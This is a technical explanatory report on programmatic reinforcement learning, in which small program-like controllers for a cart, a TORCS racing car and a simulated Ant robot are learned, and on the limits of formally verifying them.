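# Programmatic reinforcement learning for controllers: how code-like policies are learned, and why good ones can still fail verification

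## Controllers written as programs, and what it means for one to be correct

Programmatic reinforcement learning methods use trial and error to find a short computer program that controls a physical or simulated system. The program replaces the neural network used in most modern reinforcement learning. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from early programs that imitated an already trained network to later ones learned from reward alone. Most of the systems it lists are small, such as grid worlds, cars and quadrotors in two dimensions, and simulated walking robots.

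These methods search for a controller, or policy, which is a rule that maps the measured state of a system to the next control action. For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position x1 in metres and its velocity x2 in metres per second, and the action u is the acceleration its motor supplies. The cart starts at rest, four to five metres from a zero mark, and must reach the mark without hitting a buffer half a metre beyond it. Any function that takes x1 and x2 and returns u is a controller for this cart, but most such functions would do this task badly.

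Every δ seconds (one time step, here 0.1 s), the controller reads the state, computes an action and holds that action until the next reading, while the cart keeps moving. The controller and cart form a closed-loop system, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. Safety is a property of this loop, not of the controller alone. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can look sound at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

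Reinforcement learning attaches a reward R(s, a) to each step and searches for the controller with the highest average return. For one run of T steps, also called an episode or rollout, the return is the discounted sum of its rewards, so the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + β·R(s₁, a₁) + β²·R(s₂, a₂) + … + βᵀ·R(s_T, a_T) ]

where π is the controller and β, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. E stands for the average over episodes. The cart's motion has no randomness in it, so its episodes differ only in where they start, and König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, note that training usually draws start states uniformly from the permitted range. The learner cannot compute this average exactly. It runs some episodes, estimates J from them, and adjusts the controller in the direction that seems to raise it.

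Programmatic reinforcement learning adds the constraint that the controller must be expressible in a given small programming language. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the class of such controllers Π and keep the usual objective, which they write as a cost to minimise.

### From a grammar to a program

A domain grammar defines that class. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, use one that fits on three lines:

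```
E ::= C | if B then C else E
B ::= θ1 + θ2 · X ≥ 0
C ::= θ3 + θ4 · X | θc
```

"::=" means "may become", and the vertical bar separates alternatives. E, B and C are placeholders that do not appear in a finished program. X is the list of state variables, and each θ is a number or row of numbers to be learned. B stands for a linear test on the state. C stands for a control law, which is either affine (a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant) or just a constant.

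A program for the cart comes out of these rules in five replacements:

```
E
if B then C else E
if B then C else C
if θ1 + θ2 · X ≥ 0 then C else C
if θ1 + θ2 · X ≥ 0 then θc else C
if θ1 + θ2 · X ≥ 0 then θc else θ3 + θ4 · X
```

The opening move picks the branching alternative for E. The E left over at the end becomes a plain C, which stops the program from growing. Then B becomes its linear test, the "then" law becomes a constant and the "else" law becomes affine. What remains is to choose the numbers, for instance these:

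```
if x1 − 2 ≥ 0 then −1 else −x1 − 2·x2
```

While the cart is two metres or more from the mark, the program accelerates it towards the mark at a constant rate. Closer in, the program makes the cart behave like a damped spring. At five metres and at rest, the test holds and the action is −1. At one metre, moving inwards at one metre per second, the test fails and the action is −1 + 2 = +1, so the cart brakes.

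The last line of the derivation, with its θs not yet filled in, is the program's architecture. The numbers that fill them in are its parameters, and this program has seven. A neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units, a size that Wang and Zhu list for several small tasks, needs 501 parameters for the same two inputs and one output. Parameters and architectures call for different kinds of search because parameters vary continuously, while architectures are discrete. This grammar yields 14 architectures with at most two tests, and the number roughly doubles with each further test allowed. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, search for both at once. For gradients to exist, they have to replace the hard if-then-else with a weighted blend of its branches.

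The grammar also limits which controllers can be written. It allows only if/else-if/else chains with linear tests, and it has no loops or memory. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning such programs, warns that the method may settle on a readable but suboptimal program when the best strategy needs loops or temporal operators that the language lacks.

### Why anyone wants a program

Verma and colleagues give the usual reasons for using short programs instead of networks, which are that they can be easier to interpret, work better in situations outside training, and be easier to verify formally. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) likewise names interpretability and verifiability as the most common considerations besides generalisation, since a designer can choose a language whose programs people find easier to understand and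 check. Another reason is that programs can be edited directly. Someone who wants the cart to brake earlier can change the 2 in the test to a 3, and knows that only the switching point has moved.

These are aims, and the evidence that programs achieve them is patchier than people usually suggest. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) observe that the field has no clear definition of an interpretable policy. They fitted roughly 40,000 small policies (linear maps, decision trees and small neural networks) to trained networks, then rewrote them as plain sequential Python. As proxies for readability, they measured the time needed to compute one action and the size of the program in bytes. Trees computed an action faster than networks, since each decision follows only one path through the tree. But the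 program has to include every path, so a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No class was best on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off between reward and readability on a moon-landing task, while a tree did on the video game Pong. No human read the programs in this experiment, so it tests readability only through these proxies, but it is enough to discredit the inference that people can read a policy because it is a program.

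*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs in a workshop, describes programmatic policies as "usually more verifiable than neural networks". Kohler and colleagues object that one well-known comparison behind this belief used quite different software to measure verification times for trees and networks. In their own measurements, which cover only networks, the time to verify a property rises steeply with network size. So being small helps, but it is harder to tell from this how much being a program helps beyond that.

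A program can also be easy to read and still hard to predict. The cart program is about as readable as a controller gets, but nobody can tell from its one line whether the cart will hit the buffer, because that depends on a hundred rounds of the loop, with a change of law partway through.

### What counts as correct

To ask whether the cart program is correct, one first has to write down what it must achieve. The natural form here is a reach-avoid specification: get to the goal region, never enter an unsafe one. Wang and Zhu write it as

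φ_I reach φ_1 ensuring φ_2

where each φ is a condition on a single state, built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or". φ_I describes the start set, φ_1 the goal and φ_2 the safe states. For the cart:

(4 ≤ x1 ≤ 5 and x2 = 0) reach (−0.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.1) ensuring (x1 ≥ −0.5)

The conditions apply to single states, but the specification applies to whole runs. A run s₀, s₁, …, s_T that begins in the start set satisfies the specification if φ_1 holds at the last state s_T and φ_2 holds at every state from s₀ to s_T. The controller is correct if every run from the start set satisfies the specification.

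Under this definition, a cart that passes through the goal and then leaves it has failed, because only the last state counts. König and colleagues use a looser definition of "reach", which requires the cart to be in the goal at any one step up to the horizon, so the same cart would succeed. Both definitions use the state only once per time step. At its fastest, the cart travels about 24 centimetres between steps, so it could in principle pass through a thin obstacle without being inside it at any step. Wang and Zhu acknowledge this in their definition, and their verifier also covers the time between steps.

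Reinforcement learning aims for a high average return over sampled start states, whereas the specification requires the controller to succeed from every start state. When there are infinitely many start states, a controller can have a high average return and still violate the specification. For example, a controller for a system with four state variables might fail only in a small block of the start set that spans one twentieth of each variable's permitted range. The block fills 1/160,000 of the start set. If start states are drawn uniformly, failures there lower the average return by 1/160,000 of the difference between a good episode and a failed one, which is too little to detect against the noise in the learner's estimates. Testing is also unlikely to find the block, since 10,000 uniformly drawn test runs have about a 94% chance of missing it.

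If a controller passes ten thousand tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails from fewer than about 3 in 10,000 start states, provided that the system in use draws its start states as the tests did. That is enough for some purposes, but the specification allows no failing start states at all. König and colleagues add that ordinary training encounters such rare failing states only by chance and may never sample them, in which case the learner cannot learn to avoid them.

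### Proof, refutation, and neither

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that the closed-loop system satisfies its specification from every state in the start set. Running the start states one at a time is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. The standard way round this is to push the whole set through the loop at once. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows s under action a, and S₀ for the start set. The reachable set after each further step is then, in König and colleagues' notation,

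S_{i+1} = { f(s, π(s)) : s in S_i }

that is, everywhere the system can be one step later, from anywhere it could be now. If every S_i up to the horizon lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the goal, the specification holds for all runs together.

Except in simple cases, nobody can compute these sets exactly. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a larger set of some convenient shape, such as a box, that contains the whole reachable set. If the larger set stays out of the unsafe region, so does the reachable set. However, the larger set usually also contains states the system can never reach.

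A one-line system shows how inaccurate an over-approximation can become. Let the position x lie between 0 and 1, and let the controller halve it at each step by adding the action u = −0.5x. After one step the true range is 0 to 0.5. A crude verifier stores only a range for x and a range for u, without tracking how u depends on x. It adds "0 to 1" to "−0.5 to 0" and gets −0.5 to 1. The computed range widens by half at every step, while the true one shrinks by half. After ten steps the computed range is nearly 58 units wide and the true one about a thousandth of a unit. Suppose there is a wall at −0.4. The computed range crosses it on the first step, although no real run ever goes below zero. A violation that exists only in the over-approximation is called a spurious counterexample. Better set shapes track the link between x and u and would handle this system, but they also fail on harder ones.

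Verifiers of this kind are sound, meaning that a verdict of "safe" is always a proof. They are also incomplete, so they may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. Better engineering can make these failures less common but cannot eliminate them because, as Wang and Zhu note, the problem is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case.

An attempt at verification can therefore end in one of three ways. The controller is proved correct if the over-approximation stays inside the safe region throughout and ends inside the goal. It is refuted if someone finds even one real run from a permitted start state that breaks the specification, which simulation will confirm. It remains unproved if the over-approximation touches something unsafe or ends partly outside the goal, but nobody has found a real run that does the same. An unproved controller may be correct,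 or it may fail on a run that nobody has checked.

Tools do not always distinguish between a controller that is unsafe and one whose safety is undecided. The verifier of König and colleagues returns "safe" or "unsafe", and they state that an "unsafe" verdict may be inaccurate. A controller that "failed verification" may therefore have no real failing run. There are two ways to investigate an undecided case further. One is falsification, a directed search for a real failing run, though Manganaris and colleagues stress that failing to find one does not guarantee safety. The other is to split the start set into smaller pieces and verify each one separately, which keeps the over-approximations tight. König and colleagues split the start positions into 16,384 strips for a task in which an underpowered car must rock itself out of a valley. Splitting also allows partial results, such as a proof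 for nine tenths of the start set.

### What a proof takes for granted

Any such proof is relative to a model of the system, a set of starting states, a time horizon and a written specification, all chosen beforehand.

The model is the function f, or the differential equation behind it. Manganaris and colleagues consider dependence on highly accurate, deterministic models a basic limit of methods that propagate sets through a loop, and Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality among the field's open problems. The cart's model has no friction and a motor that delivers exactly the acceleration the program commands. If the real motor delivers four fifths of that acceleration, a proof about the model is still true, but it doesn't apply to the real cart.

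Start sets vary a great deal in how much they cover. König and colleagues report that earlier proofs for the car in the valley began from only 15 to 30% of the start positions that the task defines. The horizon is also usually finite, so a proof for 200 steps does not cover step 201. Wang and Zhu get around this limit for some systems. For a pendulum, they prove that every run starting in a small region around the upright position stays safe throughout the horizon and is back in that region at the end. The same argument then applies again from there, so the pendulum stays safe indefinitely.

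The specification is the easiest of the four to get wrong without noticing. The cart's specification doesn't constrain velocity, so a cart that is racing through the goal at the final step satisfies it, even though the track's designer presumably wanted the cart to stop. Kohler and colleagues call designing verification queries that cover all risks an open problem.

Researchers disagree about how much to insist on proof under these conditions. König and colleagues hold that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for safety-critical use. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees in order to handle larger systems and rely on weaker assumptions, since certainty about the future is almost never available in unstructured surroundings. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even a proof applies only to the model. Within the model, it rules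 out the rare failing block that 10,000 tests would probably miss, which no practical amount of sampling can do. How well the model matches the machine still has to be measured, with some uncertainty.

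## A racing car's program copied from a neural driver

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) founded the field and posed the problem in roughly the form it still has. Its main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator, in a practice mode that leaves out pit stops and race strategy. At each step, the controllers read 29 sensors and set two numbers, the acceleration and the steering.

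Lap times arrive too rarely to learn from, so training uses a reward at every step. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out:

r = V·cos θ − V·sin θ − V·|TrackPos|

V is the car's speed and θ its angle to the track. TrackPos is its position across the track, with 0 at the centre line and ±1 at the edges. The first term rewards speed along the track, the second is meant to penalize sideways speed in either direction, and the third penalizes straying from the centre. Every term contains V, so a car that is well placed on the track always gets a higher reward by going faster.

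### Why the search used a neural teacher

One way to find a program is to start with any program, try small changes and keep those that raise the return. Verma and colleagues argued that this works badly because the return varies irregularly from one program to the next. A slightly different constant can send the car off the track at a bend, and the car then loses the reward for the rest of the lap. When they searched without a neural teacher, they got a program that lapped the easier of their two tracks, CG-Speedway-1, in 2 minutes 7 seconds, about twice the time of their eventual program. On the harder track, Aalborg, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a race. Qiu and Zhu later learned programs without a neural teacher, so the difficulty lay partly in the search methods of 2018.

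The method that worked, Neurally Directed Program Search, first trains a neural network to drive, using a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG. It then looks for a program e whose actions are close to those of the network N:

d(e, N) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over the sensor histories h in a set H

This is an easier target than the return because each term compares two actions at one moment, without tracing an action's consequences to the end of the lap.

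The search also needs a sketch, which is a program with holes in it. The designer fixes the general form and the search fills in the rest. Formally, a sketch is a domain grammar, cut down from a larger language to suit one task. For the car, it allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard design in control engineering. A PID controller has a target for one sensor and adds up three terms: P is the current error, I is the sum of recent errors, and D measures how fast the reading is changing. The cart's law near the mark, −x1 − 2·x2, has the P and D terms alone, with a target of zero. Slightly simplified, the sketch is:

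```
E ::= C | if B then E else E
B ::= c0 + c1·s1 + … + cm·sm > 0 | B and B | B or B
C ::= c1·P + c2·I + c3·D
```

Each s is the latest reading of one sensor, and each c is a number to be found. The I term covers the five latest readings, so these programs, unlike the cart's, have a short memory.

The search then goes through these steps:

1. The network drives one lap while the search records its sensor histories and actions.
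2. The search lists program templates that the sketch allows, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers to imitate the network. It lets the closest imitators drive and starts from the one that earns the most reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. The search runs the network on the readings from that lap, to find out what the network would have done, and adds the results to the record.
4. The search generates neighbours of the current program. It turns the constants back into holes, deletes some parts and regrows them from the grammar.
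5. Bayesian optimisation tunes each neighbour's numbers. It models how the distance d depends on the numbers and uses the model to choose which values to try next. The closest imitator becomes the new program.
6. The new program drives a lap. If it earns more than the last one, the search returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and keeps the last one.

Reward only chooses the starting program and decides when to stop. Everything in between is imitation.

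Step 3 matters because an imperfect copy drifts into situations that the network never got into, such as heading for a wall, and the record of the network's own lap doesn't show what to do in them. The step comes from DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitation learning. Without it, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either track. The search also found none when Verma and colleagues removed the sketch and searched the full language.

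### Reading the result

This is the acceleration program that the search found on Aalborg, in lighter notation:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97·(0.44 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79·(RPM_before − RPM)
else 3.97·(0.40 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79·(RPM_before − RPM)
```

The program's target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.44 when the car is on the centre line and 0.40 anywhere else. The program accelerates in proportion to the shortfall, adds a little for the shortfall over the last five readings, and eases off sharply if the engine is already speeding up. For example, if the car is on the centre line with a steady engine speed of 0.40, the output is about 0.16. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.396 to 0.40, the last term subtracts almost 0.20 and the output drops slightly below zero.

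The steering program has no branch at all:

```
0.97·(0 − TrackPos) + 0.05·Σ(0 − TrackPos) + 49.98·(TrackPos_before − TrackPos)
```

It steers towards the centre line and resists sideways drift. Together the two programs use two of the 29 sensors.

The car's programs are readable but, like the cart's program, hard to predict. On a track ten metres wide, the car passes the acceleration program's test only if it is within half a centimetre of the centre line. Perhaps this happens on long straights, where the steering has time to settle, in which case the rule amounts to "go faster on straights". A separate run with a sketch that allowed no branches produced a program that was 0.04 seconds a lap slower on CG-Speedway-1, well within the variation due to starting position, and about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

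The programs were slower than the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the network averaged 54.3 seconds a lap and the program 61.6. On Aalborg, the network averaged 1:49.7 and the program 2:38.9, which is 45% longer. But the program steered much more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering actions on CG-Speedway-1 was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network. It was also less affected by faulty sensors. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and position sensors with 50% probability on that track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. They chose those two sensors because the programs depend on them, so the test did not favour the programs.

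### PROPEL: improving and copying in turn

Copying a program from a fixed network can fail in two ways. The best program may drive quite differently from the network, so close imitation would miss it, and if the network drives badly, a program that imitates it will too. Verma and colleagues addressed both problems in 2019 with PROPEL, which alternates between improving a policy and copying it into a program.

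PROPEL uses a mixed policy, h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s), where π is a program, f is a neural network and λ is a small weight. In the update step of each round, PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains the network on reward, so it learns a correction to the program. In the projection step, PROPEL searches for the program that best imitates the mixture, much as the 2018 method did. That program replaces π, and the next round trains a new correction. PROPEL needs gradients only for the network, which is differentiable.

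The paper includes a convergence theorem. If J is the cost, π₁ to π_T are the programs from T rounds and π* is the best program in the language, then

E[ (J(π₁) + … + J(π_T)) / T ] − J(π*) = O( σ·√(1/T + ε) + b )

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, b their bias, and ε the error of the imitation step. More rounds bring the average cost closer to the best possible, but ε and b limit how close it can get. These errors do not build up from round to round. However, the proof assumes that the cost is convex over the space of mixed policies, meaning that the cost of a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their costs. This probably doesn't hold in racing, where one driver may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the average of the two would hit it.

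So the evidence for PROPEL is mostly experimental. Verma and colleagues trained each method 25 times on each of five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" in place of a time means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Hand-written start | Neural driver (DDPG) | Program copied once (2018 method) | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
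| G-Track | 312.9 / 0% | 78.8 / 24% | 108.3 / 24% | 93.7 / 4% |
| E-Road | 322.6 / 0% | 89.7 / 28% | 126.8 / 28% | 119.2 / 4% |
| Aalborg | 244.2 / 0% | 101.1 / 40% | 163.3 / 40% | 147.3 / 12% |
| Ruudskogen | 340.3 / 0% | crash / 68% | crash / 68% | 124.6 / 16% |
| Alpine-2 | 402.9 / 0% | crash / 92% | crash / 92% | 256.6 / 16% |

The programs copied once crashed exactly as often as the networks they came from. PROPEL's programs crashed far less often and were faster, though still slower than the network wherever the network could usually finish. (A version that produced decision trees instead was faster on every track, but crashed more often on the three hardest.)

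Much of PROPEL's reliability in these runs came from its starting program (first column), a very simple hand-written PID controller that was slow but never crashed. PROPEL cut that controller's lap times by between 36% and 70%, but introduced some crashes. When Verma and colleagues started from a trained network instead, the share of crashes went back to 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2.

### What the proofs cover

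Verma and colleagues also verified some of their 2018 programs, using what they call "established symbolic verification techniques", but they do not name the tool. The tool named in the 2019 paper is Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Z3 took 0.49 seconds to check one property of a PROPEL program.

The 2018 properties are of two kinds, the first of which is smoothness. For the acceleration program above, if the changes between successive engine-speed readings over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is small enough to check this by hand. The changes in engine speed can move the output by at most (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32, plus a negligible amount from the I term. If the car also crosses the edge of the centre band, the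 target jumps by 0.04, which adds about 0.16 and brings the total to about 0.48, just under the bound.

The matching claim for steering is that if the changes in TrackPos add up to less than 0.006, the steering changes by less than 0.11. As printed, this is false for both steering programs in the paper. If TrackPos has been steady at 0 and then moves to 0.005, the condition holds, but the steering program above changes its output by (0.97 + 0.05 + 49.98) × 0.005, or about 0.26, and the other program by about 0.24. The bound does hold if each change is below 0.001, so the error may be in the stated condition.

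The second kind of property is a limit on the outputs. If engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and TrackPos between −1 and 1, acceleration lies between −54.53 and 53.03 and steering between −101.08 and 101.08. Verma and colleagues concede that these limits are not very useful in TORCS, since the simulator clips actions to a much narrower range.

These properties describe what the program outputs for given sensor readings, which they treat as free variables, and not how the car and the track behave together. For example, the program reaches the steering limit of 101.08 only if TrackPos goes from 1 to −1 between two successive readings, meaning the car jumps from one edge of the track to the other in a single step. A proof about the closed-loop system would rule out that jump because it would include the car's equations of motion.

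The proofs therefore don't establish that the car stays on the track. A program that always outputs zero satisfies every property proved, but it leaves the road at the first bend. Smoothness has some value because jerky steering is a real fault, but even that guarantee applies only while the readings change slowly, which depends on how the car moves. *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* (Verma, 2019) listed proving "more complex and useful properties" as future work.

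The comparison with networks was also limited. The neural driver had three layers of 600 nodes, and Verma and colleagues judged it too large for the verifiers of the day, one of which had been tested on networks at most 300 nodes wide. The programs passed checks that nobody could run on the network in reasonable time, but those checks were easy.

### Do programs generalise better?

Transfer to new tracks drew the most attention. The 2018 programs trained on CG-Speedway-1 completed races on two new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg did so on two others. The networks crashed on all four, although one covered 3,232 of Ruudskogen's 3,274 metres before crashing.

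The 2019 results were less one-sided. Five tracks give twenty pairings of a training track with a different test track. PROPEL's programs usually finished in ten of them and the networks in two. But in eight of the twenty, the training track was Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and most of the networks trained on those couldn't finish a lap even there. In the other twelve, the programs usually finished in five and the networks in two, and the network was faster in both of those. Verma and colleagues wrote that PROPEL's generalisation "still leaves much room for improvement".

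Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), dispute the usual explanation for such gaps. OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the situations in training. They suspected that the networks failed on new tracks because they had learned to drive too fast. A network that optimises the reward well on an easy track learns never to slow down, so it can fail at a sharp bend on a new track. To test this, they changed a weight in the reward to favour slower driving and kept the same kind of policy.

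In an earlier version of their work, from 2025, 13 of the 30 networks trained with the cautious reward on the easier track learned to complete laps there. Of those 13, 76% also completed one unseen track and 69% the other. Only 4 of the 15 networks trained on Aalborg learned to complete laps, but all 4 also completed both unseen tracks. With the original reward, the networks crashed on every unseen track, as in 2018.

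This is good evidence that being a program did not make the difference. It is weaker evidence that networks are now as good a choice, because the percentages exclude the more than half of networks that never learned the training track. The 2018 method transferred in all three of Rajabpour and colleagues' runs.

They found something similar in Karel, a grid world in which an agent carries out small tasks such as escaping a maze. They gave a simple network the same sparse observations as the programs, which covered only the cells next to the agent, and added the agent's last action. Networks trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells then worked on grids of 100 by 100. A network with fewer inputs has fewer accidental patterns to learn. In a third benchmark, getting a car out of a tight parking space, neither programs nor networks generalised reliably.

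Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the racing programs generalised because the search had failed to optimise them fully, and that faster programs would crash on new tracks too. Older results hint at this. The 2018 program trained on Aalborg took 159 seconds a lap there and also finished Alpine-2. PROPEL's programs averaged 147 seconds on Aalborg, but most of them crashed on Alpine-2. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question.

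*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* argues that, for any kind of policy, the set of policies that can be expressed must include one that generalises, and the search must be able to find it. In the racing and grid tasks, both programs and networks could express a good solution, and the changes to reward and observation helped the networks' training to find it. On this view, programs should have a real advantage in generalising where the solution needs something that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue.

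Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works and finding the shortest path requires remembering which cells have already been tried. FunSearch, a search system in which a language model proposes and revises programs, found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that uses a queue. The search used mazes of 20 by 20 cells, and the resulting program solved every test maze, including those of 100 by 100. A recurrent network, which also has memory, averaged a return of about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes.

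The comparison has two problems. The network did badly even on the small mazes, so its trouble was with learning the task rather than generalising. The winning program also reads the whole map and the position of the goal, then plans a route before it moves, although the problem is posed for an agent that senses only the cells around it.

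## A walking robot's program learned directly from reward

The racing programs were trained to imitate a teacher. In 2022, Qiu and Zhu instead learned a program's architecture and parameters together, using only the program's rewards.

The main example is the Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints, in a cross-shaped maze. The Ant starts at the foot of the cross, and in each episode the simulator puts the goal in one of the other three arms. If x is the distance up the maze and y the distance to the left, the start is (0, 0) and the goals are (12, 0) straight ahead, (6, 6) on the left and (6, −6) on the right. The Ant reaches the goal when it is within one unit of it.

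The grammar has the same if/else-if/else form as the cart's, but the branches contain something different. Instead of computing eight joint torques from the state, each branch mixes four walking skills named UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. Each skill is a neural network that Qiu and Zhu had already trained, on open ground, to walk in one direction. This is the program they learned, with rounded numbers:

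```
if −0.20 − 2.05·x + 0.05·y + 0.44·Gx + 0.18·Gy + 0.24·angle + 1.44·dist > 0
then 95% UP + 5% LEFT
else if −0.42 + 1.33·x + 2.20·y − 2.22·Gx + 2.13·Gy + 1.88·angle + 0.33·dist > 0
then 95% LEFT + 5% RIGHT
else 13% DOWN + 87% RIGHT
```

Gx and Gy are the goal's coordinates, dist is the Ant's distance from the start, and angle is its direction from the start. When the goal is on the left, the first test is about 3.5 at the start, so the Ant walks up. When the Ant reaches the centre of the cross, at (6, 0), the first test has fallen just below zero and the second has risen from about −1 to about 9, so the Ant turns left. When the goal is on the right, the second test stays far below zero, and the program switches from UP to RIGHT.

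### One tree that holds every program

Qiu and Zhu train with policy gradients, methods that estimate how a small change to each number would affect the average return. An ordinary if-then-else gives these methods little to work with. A small change to a test usually changes nothing, until some state crosses from one branch to the other and the action jumps. So they replace the choice with a blend:

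[if B then C else E](s) = σ(B(s))·C(s) + (1 − σ(B(s)))·E(s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns the value of the test into a weight between 0 and 1 for the "then" branch. A value of 0 gives each branch half the weight, and a value of 3 gives the "then" branch 95%. The Ant's finished program also runs in this smoothed form, so it always blends the branches, and a proof about it would have to account for the blend.

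That handles the parameters, but the architecture is still a discrete choice. Training each architecture separately to find the best one could be slow, because each run may take millions of simulated steps. Qiu and Zhu instead train all the architectures at once, adapting an idea from the automated design of neural networks.

They build a derivation tree that contains every program up to a chosen depth. Wherever the grammar offers a choice of rules, the tree keeps all the options and gives each a weight w. A softmax turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

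share of option i = e^(w_i) / (e^(w_1) + e^(w_2) + …)

The tree's action is the sum of the options' actions, each multiplied by its share. The only choice in this grammar is whether to stop or add another test, so the tree amounts to a mixture of programs, one for each number of tests from zero up to the limit.

Training then goes as follows:

1. The tree controls the robot for a batch of 50 episodes, with random noise added to its actions.
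2. The learner estimates which of these actions led to more reward than usual from the same state.
3. It holds the rule weights fixed and adjusts the parameters to make those actions more likely.
4. It holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the rule weights in the same way.
5. It repeats these steps until the reward levels off. A cap on how far each update can shift the distribution of actions limits the damage from noisy estimates.
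6. It extracts one program by going down the tree from the top, keeping the option with the largest share at each choice and deleting the others.
7. It retrains the parameters of that program, starting from the values they had in the tree.

Running all the programs at once does not take much longer than running one, because they share most of their computation. The four skills are the slow part, and the tree needs to run each of them only once per step. In the Ant tasks, computing one action took 2.3 milliseconds with the whole tree and 1.9 milliseconds with a single program of the maximum depth.

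### A small tree worked by hand

The cart from the start of the report is simple enough to follow with a calculator. If the limit is one test, the tree holds two architectures. Suppose that training has got this far:

```
no test:   −0.5·x1 − x2                             weight 0      share 0.4
one test:  if x1 − 2 ≥ 0 then −1 else −x1 − 2·x2    weight 0.405  share 0.6
```

The cart is three metres from the mark and moving inwards at two metres per second, so x1 = 3 and x2 = −2.

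- The program with no test gives −1.5 + 2 = 0.5.
- In the other program, the test has the value 3 − 2 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73. The "then" law gives −1 and the "else" law gives −3 + 4 = 1. The blend is 0.73 × (−1) + 0.27 × 1 = −0.46.
- The tree's action is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.46) = −0.08.

Now suppose the noise turns this action into −0.5 and the episode goes better than usual. The next update should lower the tree's action in this state. The parameter step can do this by changing any of the numbers in the two programs. For example, the constant −1 has a share of 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44 in the result, so changing it to −1.1 lowers the action by 0.044. The architecture step can do it by giving more weight to the program with the lower output. Raising the weight of the one-test program from 0.405 to 0.505 increases its share to 0.62 and, with the constant still at −1, lowers the action to −0.10.

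If training stopped here, extraction would keep the one-test program, and the action in this state would change from −0.08 to −0.46. Replacing the blend with an ordinary if-then-else would then change the action to −1. The tree's return was measured using the first of these actions, so it doesn't show how a cart would perform with either of the others.

### How well the programs did

Qiu and Zhu scored each episode by dividing the robot's final distance from its goal by its starting distance. A score of 0 means the robot reached the exact spot, and 1 means it got no closer. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The neural mixer is a recurrent network that blends the same pretrained skills. The copied programs imitate that network using the 2018 method, and the affine programs cannot call any skills.

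| Task | Learned program | Neural mixer | Copied program | Affine program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in the cross maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Ant with a random goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Two-legged runner over hurdles | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

In the maze, the learned program and the neural mixer performed equally well. An Ant that stops at the edge of the goal scores 0.08 or 0.12, depending on the arm, so neither method had much room to improve. The copied program did worse because imitation amplified a flaw in its teacher. The teacher network reached the right-hand goal more reliably than the other two goals, and its copy sometimes headed right when the goal was straight ahead.

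The largest gain was on the hurdles, where one of the learned programs was this:

```
95% FORWARD + 5% JUMP
```

The program has no conditional tests and reads no input, so it can't adjust its jumps to the hurdles, and any advantage it has over the network doesn't come from better decisions. The network could presumably have learned to output the same fixed mixture, but its training did not find it. The program's small search space seems to have helped, along with skills that could already handle most of the task.

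Affine programs can make a robot walk, even though they failed badly on both Ant tasks. On a standard benchmark that rewards the Ant for walking, Qiu and Zhu's affine programs scored 5,680 and a neural network scored 5,786, averaged over three runs. In the maze, a controller without pretrained skills has to learn to walk and navigate at the same time. Ordinary neural networks trained without those skills also failed to reach the goals.

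"Without oracles", in the paper's title, means that no network showed the program how to solve the maze. The robot still learned to walk through neural training, which took a million simulated steps for each of the four skills. For the maze, the search took another five million steps and retraining took three million. Training the same architecture from scratch took four million steps, but that requires knowing the architecture beforehand. On the other three tasks, search and retraining together took fewer steps than training from scratch.

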